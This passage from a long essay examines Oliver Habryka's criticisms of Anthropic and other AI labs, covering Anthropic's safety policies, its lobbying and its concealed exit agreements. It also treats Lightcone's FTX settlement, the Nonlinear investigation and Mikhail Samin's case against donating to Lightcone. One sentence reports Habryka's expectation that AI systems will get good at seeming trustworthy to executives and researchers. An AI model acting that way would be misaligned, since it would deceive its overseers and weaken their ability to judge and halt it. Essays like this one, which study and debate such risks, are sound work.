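Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful developer, is the hardest case for Habryka's argument. In January 2023 he described its plan roughly as being the good guys, doing a lot of capabilities research to get a seat at the table, and then behaving better than others would have when AI becomes dangerous. He did not think this was bound to fail, but it requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's leaders, because without that trust the company is just another competitor in an arms race. He said he was only slightly better at judging their character than that of FTX's leaders.

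Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the company's view in a 2024 comment on LessWrong. He said Anthropic exists to make it more likely that AI goes well, and hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices. He pointed to a trust, independent of ordinary shareholders, that would come to appoint most of the board. That is more than most companies offer, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's terms. OpenAI had also recently shown that a board's formal authority can mean little in practice. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

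Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The company said in 2023 that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress, and that in 2022 it had kept its first Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it. It has since released some of the most capable models in the world. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, finds some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had made them a commitment. If it did and then broke it, he considers that a reason to trust its other promises less. But he thinks that holding back a model when this was a real sacrifice suggests the reluctance was genuine, and that a company has not broken a promise if it sincerely meant to hold back and later changed its mind.

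That distinction is fair to Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't help people who relied on what the company said, such as investors or new employees who joined because they expected it to stay behind the frontier. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former employee Shaya Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see advancing it as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so he cannot have witnessed the early stages, but he worked there for nearly two years afterwards.

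Zarkesh's explanation also strengthens Habryka's argument, because it doesn't depend on doubting anyone's character. Zarkesh believes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cares immensely about the world. But if Anthropic's staff think their company is the one most likely to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic duty, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to defend, for good leaders as much as for bad ones.

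Habryka has also criticised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. McCandlish cited the policy as an improvement on ordinary corporate risk management. Critics say Anthropic trained models at a higher risk level before defining the warning-sign tests it had promised, and weakened its rules against model theft so that they no longer cover employees who already have access to the model. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's choices may have been reasonable, but that the episode shows the limits of any policy a company can amend itself, even if it follows its own amendment procedure.

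Laws would remove that difficulty, so Habryka also objects to Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed oversight agency from the bill, along with the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. In August Amodei told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The governor vetoed it in September. Anthropic could argue that it helped turn a clumsy bill into one it was prepared to defend, but critics could respond that a company which asks the public to rely on outside checks spent the summer weakening one and then gave it lukewarm support.

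A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### The secret agreements

Most of Habryka's charges against the labs are about motives or about what would have happened otherwise, but one, about OpenAI's agreement with departing staff, was a claim of fact. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for life, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI then wrote to some former employees to release them. But few confirmed this in public, as *Non-Disparagement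 Canaries for OpenAI* notes, and the secrecy made it hard to tell who was still bound.

Weeks later, Habryka wrote that Anthropic had done something similar. He said, based on private information, that the company had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to disparage it or reveal the promise. He added that he knew of no case in which it had threatened anyone's equity.

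McCandlish replied that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had begun removing them on 1 June and had never tied them to equity. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called the claim that they were unclear a seemingly straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear about the secrecy.

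In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda then confirmed that he had signed a concealed agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He had received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. His terms, too, explicitly forbade him to mention the agreement. When he asked, Anthropic released him from both the promise and the secrecy. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential agreements. Even Carlsmith, who was preparing to join Anthropic, thought McCandlish's first comment had been misleading.

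Habryka was right about the central fact, and his persistence got at least one person released. It is less clear how alike the two companies were. A start-up founder in the thread reported that both clauses were in the severance templates he had received from an investor and a law firm. An employee who turns down severance usually gives up some weeks of pay, which is much less than years of earned equity. Nanda himself did not think Anthropic had acted that badly, and another employee who left in 2023 said he had received no such offer. Habryka still thought the effect on public discussion was similar. He has a point about outsiders trying to judge the company, who cannot learn much from former employees' silence if they don't know who took money to keep quiet. But how much they were missing depends on how many people signed, and Anthropic did not give a number.

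### Whether safety researchers should work there

A safety researcher who joins a lab that makes the world more dangerous may lend it skill and a good reputation. Carlsmith gave a careful reply to this argument in 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He accepts much of the case against his new employer. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he says that in a wiser world none of them would be allowed to try.

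He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A leading lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and publish what it finds, set an example for the industry, and give warnings that governments will believe. He feels worse about the present world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but admits that this comparison can mislead because it depends on what the company's staff would be doing instead. He also thinks one person's work at Anthropic could be good even if the company were harmful overall.

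Habryka and Carlsmith therefore disagree mostly about how much difference one company makes to the race. Habryka thinks even a careful company adds to the competition, while Carlsmith argues that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's withdrawal would not stop them. Carlsmith's argument is weakest where it depends on Anthropic's future courage. He thinks the company may one day need to drop out of the race, but he is wary of assuming it would do the right thing at crippling cost to its business. One reader thought his post read like a full justification for not taking the job.

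Carlsmith kept the right to publish on AI without approval, except about his work at Anthropic, and tried to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. These precautions protect his judgement but do less about the concentration of so many safety researchers in one company, a drawback he acknowledges and accepts.

In 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy. Habryka criticised them for it. Their move fits the pattern he described in 2023, where knowledge gathered to help people prepare for AI ends up helping to build it. The founders do not see this as a betrayal, because they think faster automation would make people much better off. The case is stronger evidence that donors struggle to keep control of what they fund than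 that the founders were dishonest.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, and that colleagues who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), recounts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that when Amodei was asked on television whether AI could kill everyone, he instead replied that Coxon had not mainly been talking about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this reading of his remarks almost at once. Soares has argued for years that nobody should build superintelligence. He leaves open whether racing more safely than one's rivals can be moral, but insists that anyone who does it must also do everything possible to end the race.

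Two resignations don't show what Anthropic's staff think in general, and Zarkesh himself says that few people leave the company. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands, some at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate. In the long and mostly critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that its models are visibly better behaved than OpenAI's. Habryka leaves out this evidence for the race to the top when he describes Anthropic as merely another competitor.

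But CA23 also argues that Anthropic's plan requires a lead it won't have. As CA23 describes the plan, the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, better habits throughout the industry may be worth having without giving Anthropic the time its plan needs. Mowshowitz returns to the question of how hard the problems are, which divided readers of the office announcement. He thinks Anthropic looks good if careful engineering can solve them, but that if they are much harder, the outlook is grim whichever company is ahead.

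### Delay, and talking to the public

Habryka himself has argued for buying time. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that people worried about AI should probably try to delay it, and that doing so would be worth the conflict it would cause with the companies building it. He believed more time would considerably improve humanity's chances of survival. At that point he saw no way to make AI systems very useful for alignment research, though Carlsmith later described getting AI to solve the problem as the best hope if humanity doesn't simply get lucky. Habryka also expected AI to become good at seeming trustworthy to executives and researchers, which would make it harder to persuade anyone to stop.

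He complained that slowing AI down had become difficult even to discuss among effective altruists and alignment researchers. He said influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, including over a post about how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment. None of them had left a comment arguing against the posts.

Since then Lightcone has helped take the argument to a much larger audience. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Lightcone also built the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that calls for an international halt. It came out in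 September 2025 and became a bestseller.

Habryka claims part of the credit for *AI 2027* on Lightcone's behalf. Lightcone's design made the long, technical scenario easier to read, but its authors supplied the argument and much of the fame, and nobody can know how many people would have read a plainer page. Habryka thinks the scenario's timelines are too short. He evidently considers it useful for people to think through a detailed future even if he expects it to arrive later, though readers who remember only the year in the title may take away a forecast he doesn't share.

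Habryka's own argument from 2022 poses a more serious problem for this work. He thought one of the main effects of talking about AI risk had been to excite people about powerful AI and make them want to build it first. A vivid account of superintelligence arriving within a few years could do that again, especially for investors and governments that fear a rival. The book guards against this better than the scenario does, because it says outright that nobody should build superintelligence. Habryka can also reply that the earlier warnings mostly reached people able to start AI companies, while these reach voters and officials who could restrain those companies.

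## Effective altruism after FTX, and criticism of Habryka himself

Habryka, who had taken money from FTX, said he could judge Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than those of FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange failed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Habryka thought the fraud had grown out of effective altruism's ordinary habits, while many effective altruists saw it as one man's betrayal of the movement. In his messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he called FTX an outlier in scale but not much of one in its causes. By causes he meant a loose attitude to honesty, a somewhat deceptive way of dealing with the world, and "naive consequentialism", which means judging a plan by its expected results and dismissing the usual rules against lying. He added that he wasn't confident about the details.

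### What people knew

His evidence came mostly from his own time at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a 2023 podcast interview he alleged that people there had lied a lot, and that colleagues and board members had been surprisingly apathetic about it. One example was the Centre's merger with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Habryka believes the leaders announced and carried out the merger in the week of an EA Global conference because anyone likely to object would be too busy. He also said that some of the Centre's staff secretly answered to managers at Leverage Research, an outside group, and lied when asked about it. These are one former employee's recollections, and he offered the motive for the merger's timing as a guess.

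He did not learn from any of this that FTX was taking its customers' deposits. Others had heard more specific warnings. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that senior staff had quit Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in 2018 after a dispute with him, and that prominent effective altruists then heard complaints that he was untrustworthy.

Habryka says such warnings stay private because the person who speaks up bears the consequences. People in this network often share houses, friends and employers, and nearly all depend on the same few funders. He said many insiders shared his low opinion of one of the movement's leaders, but that he seemed to be the only one who had told the wider community.

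A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent charity, found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. This finding doesn't address Habryka's complaint, which is that people knew enough to be wary and didn't share what they knew. The complaint looks stronger in hindsight than it would have at the time. The 2018 warnings came before FTX existed, and they must have seemed less convincing once professional investors had put large sums into the company.

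The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that FTX was an effective altruist organisation, since it was a cryptocurrency exchange. Habryka replied that it also ran the FTX Future Fund, whose staff spent about half their time in FTX's offices in the Bahamas. He is right that FTX and effective altruism were close. But he relies on one enormous fraud and some unhappy years at one charity, which are not much evidence of what is normal across a movement of thousands of people.

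He also thinks that Bankman-Fried may well have meant to do good, but that this should make little difference to how the community treats him. Almost everyone who causes harm has a story in which they are behaving well. Nate Soares credits Habryka with part of a related idea, that people who exploit a community often follow the rewards on offer and sincerely believe their own excuses, rather than plotting or merely being careless. Soares admits that a mild version of this describes nearly everybody, so the idea is more useful as a warning than for identifying the next Bankman-Fried.

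### William MacAskill

Habryka was referring to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism and wrote its best-known books. Habryka said he had seen about a dozen cases in eight years where MacAskill gave up some honesty or community health for popularity and prestige. He said MacAskill had been chief executive of the Centre in name for about half a year while promoting a book and meeting rich and important people. He thought *Doing Good Better* misled readers by suggesting that the movement had chosen its causes through rigorous trials, and that *What We Owe the Future* was confused about AI. He also complained that MacAskill rarely debated with other effective altruists.

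One commenter agreed that the Centre had been a mess but doubted that MacAskill was after status. To the commenter, MacAskill seemed to find public leadership stressful, did it out of duty, and would have preferred an academic's life. Habryka saw no contradiction, because people mostly seek prestige when they think it will be useful. Another reader thought the disagreement was really about how much a movement should care about broad appeal, and that Habryka was unusually extreme in caring so little.

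A philosopher who had been at Oxford when Giving What We Can started raised an objection that is harder to answer. MacAskill and the Centre had helped build the movement's work on global poverty and farm animals, which the philosopher thought had plainly done good. The rationalist groups that Lightcone preferred had, by Lightcone's own account, probably sped up dangerous AI. If so, MacAskill did harm mainly when he repeated the rationalists' ideas. Habryka can reply that he blames himself too, since he wrote in the office messages that much of his own recent work might have been bad for the world, but then he can't claim that the rationalists have a better record.

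Habryka later talked with MacAskill and posted a correction. He had changed his mind about parts of three claims, about the half year of book promotion, a decision to concentrate the Centre's work on its grantmaking funds, and MacAskill's absence from debate. They agreed that where Habryka had been wrong, it was probably because people MacAskill had hired and supervised had lied to both of them. Habryka now thought people had taken advantage of MacAskill more than MacAskill had taken advantage of others. He still held MacAskill largely responsible for those employees and stood by most of his original judgement.

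Habryka deserves credit for publishing the correction where readers of the original could find it. He had worked under MacAskill, with one manager between them, and had told readers to allow for his bias as a disgruntled former employee. He still got some of the facts wrong, and a single conversation with MacAskill revealed the errors.

### Why groups go to extremes

In June 2023 Habryka published a theory of how people around effective altruism and LessWrong come to do reckless or immoral things. He called it his leading guess and thought it was at most 50% likely to be right. He thinks the wish to fit in explains most of the difference between people who turn "crazy" and people who don't. In his account, members of a group measure themselves against those immediately around them. If the group exists to save the world, a member proves commitment by doing something a half-hearted person would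 refuse to do. Those who are uncomfortable leave, and the people who remain set a more demanding standard for newcomers.

Alameda fits this fairly well. After the 2018 split, the people most willing to challenge Bankman-Fried had left, and those who stayed had chosen him over their colleagues. Habryka gave a much milder example from his own life in the office messages. He gave in to strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the Lightcone Offices, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

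The theory is less able to explain the fraud itself. Only a handful of people at FTX knew about it, and they hid it from most of the staff, so most of the staff can't have been conforming to it. The theory may explain why Bankman-Fried's lieutenants went along with him, but he set the standard, and it is hard to say whom he was trying to fit in with. Nearly every group also pressures its members to conform, and few groups steal billions of dollars. The theory could be tested by checking whether people with friends and income outside such a group are less likely to follow it into trouble.

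### Lightcone's own FTX money

Habryka told questioners on the EA Forum that Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022. Most of it went to the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A bankrupt company's estate, which gathers what is left for the creditors, can sue to recover payments the company made shortly before it failed, even if the recipients did nothing wrong.

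PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, records that FTX and four related companies sued in Delaware on 13 May 2024. The defendants were the Center for Applied Rationality (then Lightcone's legal parent), two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation. The main legal ground was "fraudulent transfer", a term that does not mean the recipient committed fraud.

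The FTX estate sought about $5 million, including roughly $1 million that FTX had put down as a deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. The complaint described the deposit as a loan that nobody had repaid. Habryka says Lightcone never owned this money. The purchase closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, before the deposit was returned, so it stayed with the title company handling the sale. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* quotes his statement that no FTX funds were used to buy Lighthaven. That may be true of the purchase price, but FTX's deposit did help Lightcone secure the deal.

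The complaint also said that Lightcone's parent had ignored the estate for months in 2023. Habryka confirmed he had left some of the estate's messages unanswered. He spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and every one he interviewed told him to wait. He later decided this advice had been a mistake. He wrote that "my lawyer told me so" is a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, but said he didn't feel much guilt because the stakes were high and the lawyers agreed. He would probably have judged MacAskill more harshly.

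He has a better answer to why he didn't give the money back. By the time the fraud was known, Lightcone had spent the grants or committed them in contracts, and it was in debt until the third quarter of 2023. He asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's debts. He then offered the estate about $700,000, a large share of what Lightcone had, and says the estate rejected the offer without countering.

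Effective Ventures did much more. In *habryka's quick takes*, Habryka had pointed to a court motion in which its US arm agreed to repay all $22.5 million it had received in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If so, the two charities acted differently as much because of their funders as because of their principles.

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. According to Habryka's 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the money as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay half of each grant the fund's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. The remaining $410,000 of the settlement is in effect a gift. Legal fees added roughly $600,000, or 15 percent of what FTX had given.

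Habryka says the settlement returned about half the money, though $1.7 million is about 43 percent of $4 million. He thinks bankruptcy law should protect charities better. A commenter who knew the law well replied that Lightcone had at least got some charitable work out of the grants, while FTX's victims had got nothing from them. FTX's repayment plan later promised most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts when it went bankrupt, but cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply by then.

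### The Nonlinear investigation

Habryka wants more people to say publicly what they already tell each other in private, so that misconduct is harder to hide. Lightcone tried this in September 2023, when Ben Pace published a long post on Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. Its founders had travelled and lived abroad with their employees. Two former employees, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, alleged that the founders had paid them very little, made them financially dependent, pushed them to do illegal errands such as driving without a licence, and made them afraid to complain. Pace said he had searched for negative information and was not giving a balanced picture. Lightcone paid each woman $5,000 for coming forward.

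Nonlinear asked for another week to collect evidence against the claims. Pace refused, and one of the founders threatened to sue for libel. Shortly before publication, someone who had seen a draft sent Pace screenshots that cast doubt on one of its most upsetting stories, but Pace published it anyway. The story was that Alice was ill and nobody would fetch her vegan food.

In December Nonlinear published a reply of well over a hundred pages, with messages and other records. Nonlinear said Chloe had agreed in advance to a small stipend plus housing, food and travel, a package it valued at more than $70,000 a year. The reply also included messages in which the founders offered Alice food. Some readers changed their minds, while others thought the reply attacked the two women in a way that confirmed their fears. A pseudonymous writer, TracingWoodgrains, then criticised Lightcone's process. He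 argued that an investigator who spends months gathering accusations has no excuse for refusing a week to look at the defence, and that a competent newspaper would have waited.

Habryka had defended the refusal on the day of publication. He thought the sources faced a real risk of retaliation and would be safer once the dispute was public, because they could then ask for help openly. He saw the libel threat as an example of the pressure he feared. He also guessed that a week's delay would take up about 40 hours of work, since nobody can concentrate on anything else while people are lobbying them. More generally, he thought effective altruists had kept abuse hidden by making people who wanted to report it get past one obstacle after another.

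The last of these arguments is the strongest, and it fits what he says about FTX. The argument about retaliation is weaker, because Nonlinear already knew who the two women were and what they had told Pace. Nonlinear took three months to produce its full reply, so a week would not have settled the whole dispute, but it would have been enough to check the story about the food. A small organisation's reputation can depend on a few vivid details, and readers who see the accusation don't always come back for the correction. Habryka had good reason to know this after his conversation with MacAskill.

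### Manifest and the Guardian

In June 2024 the Guardian reported that Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, had hosted Manifest, a prediction-market conference, with speakers whom the paper linked to eugenics and racist ideas. One of them was Richard Hanania, who had written for white-supremacist websites under a pseudonym when he was younger and has since disowned those articles. The headline said that Bankman-Fried had funded a group with racist ties. The article based its account of the FTX money on the estate's complaint, and the Guardian later corrected parts of the article. Even in the corrected version, Habryka's denial first appeared in the tenth paragraph and his evidence in about the fiftieth.

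Habryka defended hosting the event as part of keeping discussion open. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* he wrote that Lightcone had long opposed "various woke-ish forms of mob justice". Supporters of the conference argued that any gathering of people who think for themselves will include some whose opinions others dislike. A critic on the EA Forum agreed that the article had many mistakes but didn't accept that Hanania was just another interesting thinker.

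Lightcone did not run Manifest, but it did more than provide the venue. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, says in the same fundraising post that he got the idea for the conference while wandering around the campus, and that Habryka was enthusiastic and helped his inexperienced team with layout, catering and security. Since Lightcone took credit for the conference when it asked for donations, it could hardly disclaim any interest in who spoke there.

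### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

The most direct criticism of Habryka came in November 2025 from Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who had given money to Lightcone. Samin was about to attend Inkhaven and published his criticism at the very start, so that he wouldn't use skills he learned there against the people who taught him.

Samin's main complaint was about how Habryka treated information he had shared with him. Samin had told Habryka about an unnamed third party's plans, hoping the two would work together on something both wanted, and afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. A week later Habryka replied, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He said he wouldn't make the information public but would take it into account in his own plans. Anyone who wanted confidentiality should ask beforehand, he added, and he would usually refuse. By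 Samin's account, Habryka had also told some other people. Habryka defended his position by saying that a person who accepts information only on terms that benefit others is on the way to corruption.

Samin made his request too late to bind anyone, and Habryka's habit of refusing requests for secrecy has served outsiders well, as when he used private information to disclose Anthropic's concealed agreements. But Samin sensibly distinguished secrets that hide wrongdoing from plans that early disclosure would spoil. Habryka's rule treats them the same, so people with innocent plans will learn to tell him less. Readers couldn't judge how much harm Habryka did in this case, because Samin described neither the plans nor the third party. One commenter, who also advised against donating to Lightcone, found Samin's argument unpersuasive for that reason.

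Samin added that Habryka puts personal conflicts ahead of shared goals, since the third party also said it wanted to stop AI from killing everyone. Habryka did talk to its representatives but was not persuaded. He has argued since FTX that a group's stated aims are a poor guide to how it will behave, so a shared aim was unlikely to be enough for him. Samin also passed on a friend's fear that Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong, though he gave no example of this happening. He asked for a promise that Habryka would read them only with good cause and his colleagues' knowledge.

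His objection about Lighthaven is more serious. Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken at an event there. When Samin asked about it, Habryka said he would rent the campus to AI labs even for recruiting capabilities researchers, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. Samin pointed out that Lighthaven promises on its website to host events that improve humanity's long-term trajectory, and some of his friends regretted donating when they heard about the policy. A high enough fee might fund work that outweighs the harm, but it doesn't address one of Habryka's reasons for closing the Lightcone Offices, which was that they were helping to supply those same labs with staff.

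Samin weakly suspected that running a website shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* puts LessWrong's cost at more than $1 million a year. Habryka expected LessWrong to take up about 65 percent of the time of Lightcone's general staff, who write the software, moderate and do whatever else is needed. He calculated that ordinary web advertising would bring in only about $40,000.

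Samin said he would still feel fine about giving to LessWrong as a thank-you, but no longer to Lighthaven. In 2025 the campus earned about $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million. Donations covered the difference, plus $1 million in interest on the campus that Lightcone had deferred from the year before.
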